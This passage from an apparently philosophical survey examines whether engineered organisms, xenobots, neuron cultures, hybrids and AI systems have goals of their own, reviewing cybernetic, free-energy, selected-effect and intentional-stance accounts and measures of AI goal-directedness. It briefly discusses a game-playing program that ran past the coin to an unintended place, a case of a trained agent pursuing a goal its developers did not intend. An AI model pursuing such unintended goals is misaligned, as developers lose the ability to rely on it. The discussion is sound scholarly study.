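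The parts of this cell maintain one another as they do in any bacterium, and the cell dies if they stop. The researchers wanted the smallest genome that could support life, but nothing the cell does serves that aim. On the organisational account, the cell's goal is its own existence, as it was before the researchers removed any genes.

The answer is less certain under Di Paolo's account. The researchers kept their cells warm and supplied them with a rich broth, so they could remove many genes that help a natural bacterium cope with shortage and stress. If they could take this further, they would have a cell that produced itself but could do nothing about worsening conditions. That cell would still have a goal under Mossio and Bich's 2014 argument, but Di Paolo would have to say that no state short of death was worse for it than any other. The two accounts lead to the same conclusion for nearly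 every natural organism, so a minimal cell is one of the few cases where a biologist could see them differ.

JCVI-syn3.0 also grew in irregular shapes and sizes. Researchers later restored 19 genes and found that seven of them mattered for normal shape and division. The misshapen cells were defective compared with ordinary bacteria, but they lived and multiplied, so like the goat with two legs, they were not defective by the standard of their own viability.

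In 2023 Jay Lennon's group at Indiana University reported on a minimal cell of this kind that had evolved for 2,000 generations. Losing so many genes had cut the cell's fitness by more than half, but its descendants regained all the lost fitness through mutations that nobody had designed. This is good evidence that a designed lineage can adapt in ways its designers did not choose, but it is not evidence that any single cell had a goal, because selection would have had the same effect if none did.

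### When survival and design conflict

A bacterium that makes insulin for a drug company puts amino acids and energy into a protein it cannot use. Suppose these cells double every 60 minutes, and mutants that have lost the insulin gene double every 50. The ratio of mutants to producers then doubles every five hours. If a vat starts with one mutant for every million producers, the two will be equal in number after about 100 hours. Manufacturers limit the problem by keeping the gene switched off until the culture has grown.

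The mutant has failed by the company's standard but done well by its own. Some designers deliberately build in this conflict by giving a bacterium a kill switch, such as a gene for a toxin that becomes active if the cell escapes from the laboratory. In 2015 two American teams instead altered *E. coli* so that it could not live without an amino acid that does not occur in nature.

| Event | Effect on the cell's survival | Effect on the designer's purpose |
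|---|---|---|
| A mutation disables the insulin gene | Good: the cell grows faster | Bad: the cell makes no insulin |
| The cell escapes and the kill switch works | Bad: the cell dies | Good: the cell cannot spread |
| The synthetic amino acid runs out in the vat | Bad: the cell dies | Bad: production stops |

The designers of the bacterium that needs the synthetic amino acid chose one of the limits of its viability, much as the engineer chose the battery level at which the delivery robot returns to its charger. The robot survives a flat battery, but the bacterium cannot make its proteins without the amino acid, and it dies. A designer can therefore set a limit on which a system's existence depends. If a system's goals depend only on its present organisation, avoiding a shortage of the amino acid is as much the cell's own goal as finding sugar.

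Insulin has a function for the company, but whether it has one for the cell depends on what counts as the system. Within the cell's own membrane, making insulin uses up resources without helping to maintain the cell. If the factory counts as part of the system, making insulin helps to keep the strain in existence, because technicians feed the strain and keep frozen samples of it for its insulin. The same reasoning gave the sound of the heartbeat a function once medical care was included, and it is no more convincing here.

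### Whether engineered organisms are artefacts

Philosophers of synthetic biology disagree about whether to call such organisms artefacts. Keekok Lee calls plants and animals that people have bred or engineered "biotic artefacts". In her view they exist in their present form because of human intentions, and human purposes have displaced their own. Beth Preston replies that farmers have been making living artefacts for about ten thousand years, so synthetic biology has not introduced a new kind of thing.

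Sune Holm imagines "Paley organisms", which a designer has built from scratch. They are named after William Paley, the theologian who compared organisms to watches. A Paley organism has no ancestors, so a theory that bases function on natural selection cannot explain what its heart is for. If the designer's intention determined its function instead, the heart would be for whatever the designer had in mind, even if it also kept the animal alive. Holm prefers the organisational account, which doesn't depend on ancestry.

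Much of this dispute goes away if "artefact" describes how a thing came to exist and "organism" describes how it works now. The insulin-making bacterium is then both. Lee's claim about displacement is harder to accept, because the engineered cell still feeds, repairs itself and divides, and the company depends on its doing so. Engineering adds human purposes that sometimes work against the cell's own, but it would displace the cell's purposes only if the cell stopped maintaining itself.

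### Xenobots

A xenobot is a small mass of living frog cells in a shape that no frog has. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020) describes how Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues made the first ones. They used artificial evolution to design simulated bodies from two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted like heart muscle, and selected for the distance a body travelled in ten seconds. They ran this process 100 times from different starting points and discarded designs that worked only when the muscle contracted with the right timing, as well as those they could not build.

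To make a xenobot, the researchers let stem cells from early frog embryos clump together, then carved the clump with forceps and a fine hot wire. They added cells that would become heart muscle in the places specified by the design. The finished body had no nervous system. In 27 ten-minute trials, six xenobots of one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They travelled much less far when turned upside down, also as predicted, so the designed shape was responsible for the movement. The xenobots lived for days or weeks without food and closed cuts in their bodies.

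Groups of xenobots also pushed loose particles into piles. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells. This time the xenobots were spheres of about 3,000 cells that swam by beating tiny hairs. The researchers put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together, and over five days they grew into new swimming spheres. No spheres formed in dishes without xenobots.

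In four of five trials, the spheres produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. An evolutionary program then suggested that a C-shaped parent would gather bigger piles of cells. In three trials, C-shaped xenobots produced two, three and four generations, raising the average from 1.2 to 3. The two-generation trial ended early because of a fungal infection. But the offspring of C-shaped parents were spheres, so they did not inherit the shape that had made their parents better at reproducing. People also did much of the work by moving the offspring to a new dish, supplying fresh cells each time, and picking the 12 largest to continue.

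A xenobot's living cells together form a skin, hold their shape and heal. Kriegman and colleagues say that xenobots maintain an "externally imposed configuration", which fits because a person set the boundary and the tissue then maintained it. But xenobots cannot eat. Spherical xenobots ran on energy stored in the frog's egg, and after 10 to 14 days they shed cells and deteriorated.

A bacterium gets food by swimming, but a xenobot gains nothing by walking and uses up its stored energy. By Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency, the walking resembles the Parkinsonian tremor because it doesn't meet any need of the body. It succeeds only by the researchers' standard, so its purpose is entirely the designer's. When the same xenobot closes a cut, however, the purpose is the xenobot's own, because healing helps keep the body in existence and nobody selected the design for that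 ability.

The heart muscle in xenobots is a good test for theories of function. Selection theories imply that it is still for pumping blood, because that is why frogs have it, and that it fails to do so in a body with no blood. For the designers, it is for walking. On the organisational account, it has no function in the xenobot, because its beating does not maintain the xenobot. This last answer sounds odd, but it fits the facts better than saying that the muscle malfunctions in every xenobot.

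Other researchers have grown *biobots* that assemble themselves from adult human cells, so no one has to sculpt them (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, 2023). The cells form the biobot's boundary, although experimenters still choose the cells and culture conditions. How much help a biobot needs also depends on the source of its cells. *Biological Robots* (2023) points out that frog cells survive in fresh water without food, while mammalian cells would need nutrients, growth factors and a controlled supply of carbon dioxide.

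### Bongard and Levin's case against a sharp line

Bongard and Levin, two of the xenobots' makers, think that such systems undermine the contrast between organisms and machines. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they argue that people who insist on the contrast have old machines in mind. Nicholson, for instance, holds that machines are efficient and can be stopped, taken apart and put back together. Bongard and Levin reply that programs now evolve designs full of redundant parts, and that nobody can explain a large neural network by inspecting its connections one at a time. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin complains that many defenders of the contrast never say which machines they mean.

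Bongard and Levin concede that some differences between organisms and machines remain for now. In an organism, cells, organs and the whole body each pursue their own goals and sometimes compete, which the parts of a robot rarely do. They expect engineers to copy this arrangement. They propose replacing the two categories with a continuous space, in which one axis runs from evolved to designed and another measures autonomy.

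Their other argument is about hybrids. Even if only living matter can have real preferences and goals, engineers can connect living tissue to electronics so closely that the two work as one system, and Bongard and Levin presume that the whole system then has preferences and goals. They ask where anyone could draw the line in a swarm of part-living robots whose composition keeps changing.

Hanna (2024), in *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, The Dependency of The Mechanical on The Organic*, answers Bongard and Levin by making the mechanical depend on the organic. An organisational theorist can reply more simply that a continuous range between two cases doesn't show that they are alike. Closure is also a different criterion from Bongard and Levin's two old ones, material and origin, so a designed cell can have closure and an evolved virus particle may lack it. Bongard and Levin even list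 a system's causal closure, citing Montévil and Mossio, among the variables that determine its place on their scale.

Their definition of a machine also makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. They call a system a machine if it extends an agent's ability to change the world, its parts are some way removed from raw materials, and design or evolution produced it. They include domesticated animals. Kant's ox is then a machine because a farmer ploughs with it, but it is still an organism with its own purposes. They have shown that a machine can have an intrinsic purpose, but not that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic purposes has disappeared.

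The argument from hybrids also has a gap. A person with a pacemaker has preferences, and in a sense so does the combination of person and pacemaker, but it doesn't follow that the pacemaker contributed to those preferences. Whether a hybrid as a whole has a goal, or only contains something that has one, depends on how its parts are related.

### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs and several universities connected living neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew about 800,000 cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Electrical pulses in one area signaled the ball's position, and a program moved the paddle up or down according to the activity in other areas.

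The culture received the same brief pulse whenever the paddle hit the ball, and four seconds of random stimulation whenever it missed. The researchers chose these signals based on the free energy principle, a theory that nervous systems act to make their input more predictable. In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer after the first five minutes than during them, though the neurons still played poorly. Chips without cells did not improve, and neither did cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses.

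The title of their article said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023 Fuat Balci and about 30 other scientists objected in the same journal that the experiment showed neither sentience nor intelligence. Kagan and colleagues answered that they had defined sentience as responding adaptively to sensory impressions. By that definition the claim is modest and probably true, but it doesn't imply that the neurons felt anything, as most readers would take "sentience" to mean.

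The experiment is also weak evidence that the neurons had the goal of hitting the ball, because the researchers attached the predictable signal to hits and could have attached it to misses. A simpler explanation may be enough. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom found that cultured neurons would learn a response if the experimenters stopped stimulating them each time they produced it. Stimulation may keep changing the connections between neurons until the network does something that ends the stimulation, which would make the culture similar to Ashby's homeostat.

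Unlike the homeostat's magnets, each neuron maintains itself and can die. But the score doesn't affect whether it survives, because the technicians feed winning and losing cultures alike. If they made the sugar supply depend on the score, hitting the ball would help keep the neurons alive, and the activity would be much closer to a bacterium's swimming. The link would be engineered, like the need for a synthetic amino acid, but the organisational account gives no reason to discount it for that.

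### Organoids, muscles and plants

Since then, researchers have given neurons other bodies and tasks. In *Hybrid Life*, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which cultured rat neurons controlled a wheeled robot and learned to navigate. They think neurons in a dish could be a basis for complex cognition but have little autonomy without a body. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a machine that lets customers program the inputs to a culture of human neurons. The machine keeps the neurons alive for up to six months, but they do nothing to maintain it.

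An organoid is a small piece of tissue, grown from stem cells in culture, that resembles part of an organ. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported training organoids of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. An algorithm chose each stimulation based on which earlier ones had been followed by better performance. With stimulation chosen this way, the organoids reached the researchers' standard in 46% of training cycles, compared with under 5% when the stimulation was random or absent. The improvement disappeared after a 45-minute rest.

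Where we draw the system's boundary affects what we count as the learner. The organoid's connections changed, but the algorithm stored the record of what had worked and selected what to try next. If the system includes the algorithm, it improved by its own efforts, but if it is only the tissue, it was trained from outside. Either way, the researchers chose the task, and neither the tissue nor the computer is harmed when the pole falls.

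In 2025 a team from the University of Tokyo and Waseda University built an 18-centimetre plastic hand with fingers pulled by bundles of cultured human muscle. It could make the scissors gesture from rock, paper, scissors. The muscle weakened after ten minutes of stimulation and recovered after an hour's rest, which a motor would not do. So the muscle maintains itself to some extent, provided it stays in a nutrient liquid. But closing the fingers does not bring it nutrients, and the hand does not repair it, so the movement serves the engineers' purposes, as a xenobot's walking does.

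Some artists and engineers have reversed this relation. Baltieri and colleagues describe potted plants on robotic wheels that travel to sunny spots and grow faster as a result, and a six-legged robot that carries moss and adjusts its behaviour to the moss's need for light and water. These systems resemble the imaginary candle on a cart that drives towards fresher air, except that a plant, unlike a flame, clearly has closure. The robot's actions succeed or fail according to whether they meet the plant's needs.

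This wheeled plant robot is the best candidate so far for a machine whose activity serves an intrinsic purpose, but the purpose belongs to the plant. If the wheels jam, the plant does nothing to repair them and is no worse off than any other houseplant. A cockroach fitted with steering electronics is the opposite case, because the insect still maintains itself but an operator decides where it walks.

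### A person and a device

Tomczyk (2024) claims in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a person and an artefact can together be an autonomous agent, which is the strongest claim made for hybrids of people and devices. She starts from the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. On their view, someone working out a problem with a computer forms a single cognitive system with it, because each step on the screen affects the person's next thought and each thought affects the next step.

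Tomczyk then applies the three conditions of agency to the person and the computer. They set themselves apart as a unit by working together on a task, they are a source of activity in their surroundings, and they regulate what they do to achieve something of value, with the value coming from within the pair. She concedes that the person fulfils each condition, and that intention and responsibility belong to the person alone. She thinks this doesn't matter, because the conditions do not specify which part of a system must fulfil them. The pair as a whole is not alive, so a system need not be alive to be an agent.

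The concession is a bigger problem for her view than she acknowledges. If one part can meet the conditions for the whole, then a driver and a car are also an agent, and so are a carpenter and a saw that jams and bends. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde also required the processes in an agent to sustain one another. A person and a laptop don't meet this condition, because the person can live without the laptop and the laptop lasts just as well in a drawer. The pair acts as a unit but doesn't maintain itself as one, so its goal comes from the person.

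An insulin pump is a better example for her. In type 1 diabetes the body has stopped making insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers. The person charges and refills the pump, and will die if it stops and nothing replaces it. Each maintains the other, as the warehouse robot's arm and printer did, and the pair can rely on outside factories without violating closure.

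A clinician or the user chooses the pump's target, perhaps 6 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood, and a runner may raise it before a race. Some targets are better than others because there are glucose levels, which nobody chooses, at which a person loses consciousness or falls into a coma. The person and the pump therefore have a goal together in a way that the person and the laptop do not. That goal is to stay alive, which the person's body was already doing before it had the pump. The pump has become part of how the body pursues this goal, and it doesn't add a goal of its own.

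Tomczyk also argues that groups can be agents, and this supports her conclusion about life better than the computer example does. A club can keep its rules after all its founders have left, and the rules shape the members who go on to enforce them. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its enzymes. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating a group's components as acts of communication, each of which gives rise to others. Mingers replies that people, not other communications, produce communications. Even if Luhmann is right, the argument for groups depends on a self-sustaining cycle of communications, which a person with a laptop doesn't need to have.

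### Redrawing the boundary

Tomczyk relies on an argument about boundaries from Cummins (2014), *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had said that the kitten was not an agent when its mother moved it closer to warm it. Cummins draws the system's boundary around the whole family instead of the kitten. The source of the movement is then inside the system, the warmth still serves a need inside it, and all three conditions for agency seem to hold, even though nothing about the cats has changed.

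He takes this to show that agency depends partly on how an observer frames a situation. In doubles tennis, some movements make sense in relation to a player's body and others in relation to the team. He thinks that observers who call something an agent slightly take its side, and that no test can separate goals a system generates from goals someone has imposed on it.

Most hybrids likewise gain an ability they lack if we draw the system's boundary more widely. A xenobot does not reproduce without help, but a laboratory that contains xenobots, stem cells and biologists does produce more xenobots. An organoid and its training algorithm, taken together, choose their own training, which the organoid alone does not do. If every new boundary created a new agent, we could not say whose goal a hybrid has until somebody chose a boundary.

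Cummins admits in a footnote that a mother and her kittens may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which weakens the example considerably. The kittens depend on their mother for milk and warmth, but she would survive without them. The dependence runs one way, as it does between the plank and the rolling ball, so the family lacks closure. Describing the family as one thing does not make its members maintain one another. The laboratory also lacks closure, since the biologists do not need xenobots to live, but the person with the insulin pump has it.

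Observers still have some choice about where to draw the boundary. Closure can hold at more than one level, as it does in a cell and in the body that contains it, so they have to say which level they mean. The test also needs a time scale, because a pump failure that makes no difference to the user for a minute may be fatal if it lasts several days. Cummins is right that people should state the boundary they are using, but the facts about dependence rule out most of the boundaries they could draw.

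### AI as an extension of human agency

Like Tomczyk, Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, thinks that people should stop treating humans and machines as separate, but he reaches a different conclusion. He sees AI as an extension of human action, neither merely a tool nor a subject like a human being. A translation program, for example, has learned from texts that people wrote for their own reasons, and it works on a sentence that somebody wants to understand. Noller argues that human purposes are therefore present in the data, the training and the use. In his view, AI's own performance always needs a purpose that "it receives from outside".

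Tomczyk treats the person and the device together as the agent, whereas Noller holds that the agency remains human and the device extends it. Noller's description suits the laptop better, because it does not require the person and the laptop to form a unit that maintains itself. It fits the insulin pump less well, because the pump also helps keep alive the person whose purposes it extends.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) observes that people can give an AI system an end and some constraints and leave the means to the system. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger names a destination, and the car brakes for a cyclist without being told to. The passenger has less control as the car determines more of the means, but on Noller's view the trip still has only the purpose that the passenger gave it.

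That view has trouble explaining the game-playing program that ran past the coin to a place nobody wanted it to go. Noller could call the program a badly made extension, like a crooked pair of glasses, but unlike glasses, it steered round obstacles to reach the wrong place. To say that all of an AI system's purposes come from people, he would have to deny that this persistent behaviour had a purpose, or broaden "from people" to include anything that results from what people did.

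It also matters whose purposes a device extends. Noller mentions filter bubbles, in which a company's software shows users whatever will keep them on its site. Someone who opens a phone to check the weather and is still watching videos an hour later has been extending the company's purposes as well as her own, perhaps more than her own. She and the phone form a tightly coupled system by Clark and Chalmers's standard, because every swipe changes what comes next. If this coupling were enough to give the pair a goal, it would be hard to say whether the goal was to check the weather or to sell advertisements.

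## Accounts of goal-directedness that need no intrinsic purpose

Several theories identify a system's goal without first settling whose goal it is. They define the goal by how the system behaves, by the selection that shaped it, or by how well attributing the goal to the system predicts what it will do next. None of them requires the system to produce itself, so they apply equally to organisms, machines and hybrids. Autonomy theorists mostly accept that these theories describe something real, but deny that it amounts to purpose.

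### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to predict where a plane would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a present state and a target.

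Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this idea into a general theory. They proposed studying any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside what it is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a torpedo hits a ship. They called purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object corrects its behaviour using signals about how far it is from the goal.

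Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the left of a ship. If it corrects half of its error every second, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If it instead turns two and a half times as far as it should each time, it ends up 15 degrees to the right, then 22.5 degrees to the left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Treating people and torpedoes in the same way led them directly to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

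Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines are purposeful. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. The researchers called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning only that seeking a target is part of how it works. Autonomy theorists instead use "intrinsic" for a goal that comes from the system's own organisation.

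In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that a cat may wait at a mouse hole when there is no mouse inside, so the cat cannot be receiving signals from its goal. A cybernetician could say that the cat compares what it sees with an internal representation of a mouse. But the definition would then depend on something inside the cat, which the method was supposed to ignore.

In his 1953 critique of cybernetics, Hans Jonas argued that animals have needs and a target-seeking torpedo does not. The torpedo has sensors to detect a ship, a rudder to change course, and feedback to connect the two. An animal has all of this too, but in Jonas's view its metabolism also forces it to keep obtaining food, and hunger gives it a reason to connect what it senses with how it moves. The torpedo would be no worse off if an engineer swapped two wires so that it steered away from ships.

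In addition to their objection that the cybernetic definition leaves out who sets the target range, Mossio and Bich argue that feedback stabilises an organisation that must already exist. In an organism, that organisation also produces and maintains the parts that carry out the feedback, which the cybernetic definition does not account for.

A cybernetician can accept all of this and reply that a definition of purpose need not mention everything important about organisms. Nahas argues that this omission matters. A knife's purpose depends on the person who made or uses it, and if every purpose were given from outside in this way, nobody would have a purpose to give. This is a good argument that some agents have purposes of their own, but it does not show that those purposes come from self-production. A cybernetician could still say that they come from feedback.

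### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal-directedness that an observer could check in any system. Babcock and McShea adopt his two main signs, persistence and plasticity, in *Agency as Internal Control*. A system is persistent if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it tends to find that course from many starting points.

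A marble in a bowl seems to pass both tests, since it rolls back when someone pushes it and reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the quantities involved can vary independently. The force that pulls the marble back depends by physical law on the marble's position, so the two cannot vary independently. In a heated room, however, the boiler could be on or off at any temperature, and only the thermostat links the boiler to the temperature. A thermostat therefore has a goal on Nagel's account, as does a bacterium.

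Fulda uses the same two signs to argue that goals explain something that a description of mechanisms leaves out. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. If we know that the cheetah wants to catch the gazelle, we can work out what it would have done in another chase, which we can't do from a list of its muscle contractions in this one. Fulda thinks the organisational account explains how an agent is physically built but does not cover this use of goals in explanation.

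Yet Fulda also holds that a guided missile's goal is only derivative, while a cheetah's goal is its own. The missile, like the cheetah, would have turned left if its target had. If the two behave alike, the difference must come from something other than persistence and plasticity. To resolve this, Fulda identifies agents by their behaviour, then uses closure of constraints to explain how matter can behave in this way. An autonomy theorist could accept this distinction between identifying agents and explaining their behaviour, and treat Nagel's signs as good evidence of a goal rather than as what a goal is.

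### Direction from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea's field theory holds that a system is persistent and plastic because a larger physical structure surrounds it and guides it wherever it goes. For example, a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to leave the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to stay on course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

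Babcock and McShea argue that a route stored in the beetle's brain would be much less reliable, because a single knock could put every later step in the wrong place. The light is still there after the knock, so the beetle can correct itself. Similarly, they argue that chemical gradients extending across many cells guide each cell in a developing embryo, since a gene inside one cell does not encode that cell's position in the body.

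On this theory, even a rock falling down a well is directed towards an end, though only minimally, because gravity guides it. Babcock and McShea reserve agency for systems in which the guiding field is mainly internal. They compare a swimmer dragged out to sea by a current with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both have a direction, but in the second swimmer's brain, large patterns of activity corresponding to the wish for quiet direct the smaller centres that control movement. A bacterium is also an agent to some degree, because it has layers of internal structure and controls its own flagellum, the filament that propels it.

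Field theory explains steering well, but it has more trouble explaining why a system goes in one direction rather than another. Polarised light can help a beetle keep to a straight line, but it would help equally if the beetle were walking back to the pile. The sky looks much the same from either side of the pile, so the beetle has to contribute something too, although Babcock and McShea say that only the light carries the information about which way is away from the pile.

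Bacteria raise the same problem. *Azospirillum* stops swimming towards a chemical it can no longer metabolise, even though the surrounding gradient has not changed. Babcock and McShea could say that a field inside the bacterium causes the change in behaviour, as the wish for quiet does in the swimmer. They see no conflict in principle between their theory and closure of constraints. However, if an internal state determines which gradients the bacterium follows, an external field explains how the bacterium reaches the food but not why food is its goal, which was the autonomy theorist's question.

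### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, a more mathematical descendant of cybernetics. It starts from the fact that an organism spends its time in only a few of the states that are physically possible. A fish, for instance, is nearly always in water. If o is an observation and p(o) is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives it, then:

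surprisal = −ln p(o)

If a fish's model gives being in water a probability of 0.99 and being on land 0.01, the surprisal is about 0.01 for water and 4.6 for land. An organism usually cannot calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. According to the theory, it instead minimises free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprisal. It can do this by changing its model to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits the model, as a stranded fish does when it flops back into the water.

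This describes many systems. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, acknowledge that one can describe even evolution as minimising free energy, but they don't want to say that it has goals as people do. They therefore distinguish systems by how far their models extend in time. Some systems minimise free energy only in the present, while others also compare the expected free energy of different possible actions, which amounts to planning. For Beni and Friston, only planners have goals in the full sense, meaning intended future states that may or may not come about.

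This criterion nearly reverses the autonomy theorists' verdicts. A delivery robot that simulates three routes and takes the best one seems to meet it, while a bacterium that only reacts to recent changes in the sugar around it does not. In 2022, Di Paolo, Thompson and the roboticist Randall Beer argued from an enactive perspective that the free energy principle does not fit the way living systems keep changing their own organisation, as a tadpole does when it becomes a frog.

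What a system expects can also differ from what is good for it. A hen that has spent its life in a cramped cage should find the cage unsurprising, but few people would conclude that the cage is good for it. A defender could say that the hen inherited its most basic expectations from ancestors that lived in the open. The standard by which the cage is bad would then come from evolutionary history.

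### Goals from a history of selection

Selected-effect theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, take this view explicitly. On their account, a heart is for pumping because hearts that pumped helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump, because the history that gave it this function has not changed. The organisational account has more difficulty explaining this kind of malfunction.

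Mossio and Bich think that such theories find a purpose only in the lineage. They also accuse these theories of epiphenomenalism, meaning that the purpose has no effect in the individual. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would swim, feed and repair itself as well as an ordinary one, but it would have no selected functions. Mossio and colleagues base functions on an organism's current organisation partly to avoid this result.

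To the objection that evolutionary history plays no part in what an organism does now, Ernst Mayr replied that natural selection had produced a genetic programme, which he thought controls the organism today. Mossio and Bich object that this singles out one part of the cell and neglects the processes that make the cell a unit. Mayr's reply also has a separate problem, because the genes would have the same effects today if they had arisen by chance.

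Training may give an AI system the relevant kind of history. The clearest examples are the robots Di Paolo produced by artificial evolution, because a program repeatedly copied the most successful variants. Developers seldom produce language models this way. They first adjust a model's weights to make it predict text more accurately. In reinforcement learning, they then have it produce several answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Although no models reproduce in this process, a tendency can become stronger because of its past effects.

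Justin Garson has proposed a version of the theory that could cover this. In his version, a part can acquire a function because its effects caused it to be kept while other parts disappeared, as happens with some connections between brain cells. But the parts must belong to a population in which some last longer than others, and it is not obvious that the weights of a single network form such a population.

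If training does count, it is still hard to say which goal it selected. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in frogs, which snap at small dark things moving past. In the frog's natural surroundings these are mostly flies, so selection could have favoured catching flies or catching small dark things. The game-playing program that ran past the coin is a similar case, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. If training selected the program to reach the coin, it malfunctioned when the developers moved the coin, but if training selected it to run right, it worked correctly.

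Selected-effect theories also face the charge of epiphenomenalism when applied to models. Suppose that training produces one file of weights and a random number generator happens to produce an identical file. The two models would respond identically to every prompt, but on a selected-effect theory, only the trained one could have goals. A selection theorist can fairly say that history explains why the trained file has these weights, whereas the other file has them by luck. But this distinction doesn't help predict what the models will do next.

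### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett bases his theory on prediction. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will move its queen out of danger without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, a system really has a goal if this strategy works reliably. The strategy also works on a thermostat, but adds little, because anyone who understands the switch can already predict what the thermostat will do.

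MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice, in simplified form:

MEG = average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and p(a) is the probability of that action under a model in which the system pursues the goal. The model has a setting for how consistently the system pursues the goal, and one chooses the setting that best predicts the behaviour. The formula measures how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

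Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the average of ln p(a) is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

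They tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a target while the wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. An optimal agent's score also fell when they made the target larger, because reaching a larger target is easier and so is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. So if a bacterium's swimming affects its survival only through the sugar it reaches, it will score at least as high for reaching sugar as for surviving. The score therefore cannot establish the autonomy theorists' view that survival is the goal and sugar only a means.

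The result also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. A system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model by the text it writes would reveal little. A low score may mean only that nobody tested for the right goal.

Autonomy theorists object that a goal useful for prediction may belong to the person making the prediction rather than to the system. Dennett thinks organisms' goals are no more intrinsic than machines' goals. He imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States but is correct in Panama, though the machine's workings haven't changed. Dennett argues that the purpose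 of an organism's internal states similarly depends on what natural selection favored them for.

An autonomy theorist can answer that a bacterium which takes in a poison instead of sugar is damaged, whatever anyone uses the bacterium for. This is a real difference from the drinks machine, but Dennett could accept it and still ask why the damage counts as the bacterium's mistake, unless one already assumes that its goal is to survive.

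### Measuring goals in AI agents

An AI agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness, GD, as follows:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the agent's abilities should allow 17 cm, and it averages 16.5 cm, its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A weak agent can have a GD of 1 if it does as well as it can.

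To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the abilities separately. In one test, a model had to work out the height of a single simulated block from measurements with random errors. In another, it had to build a particular arrangement. They then simulated how well the model would do on the larger task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

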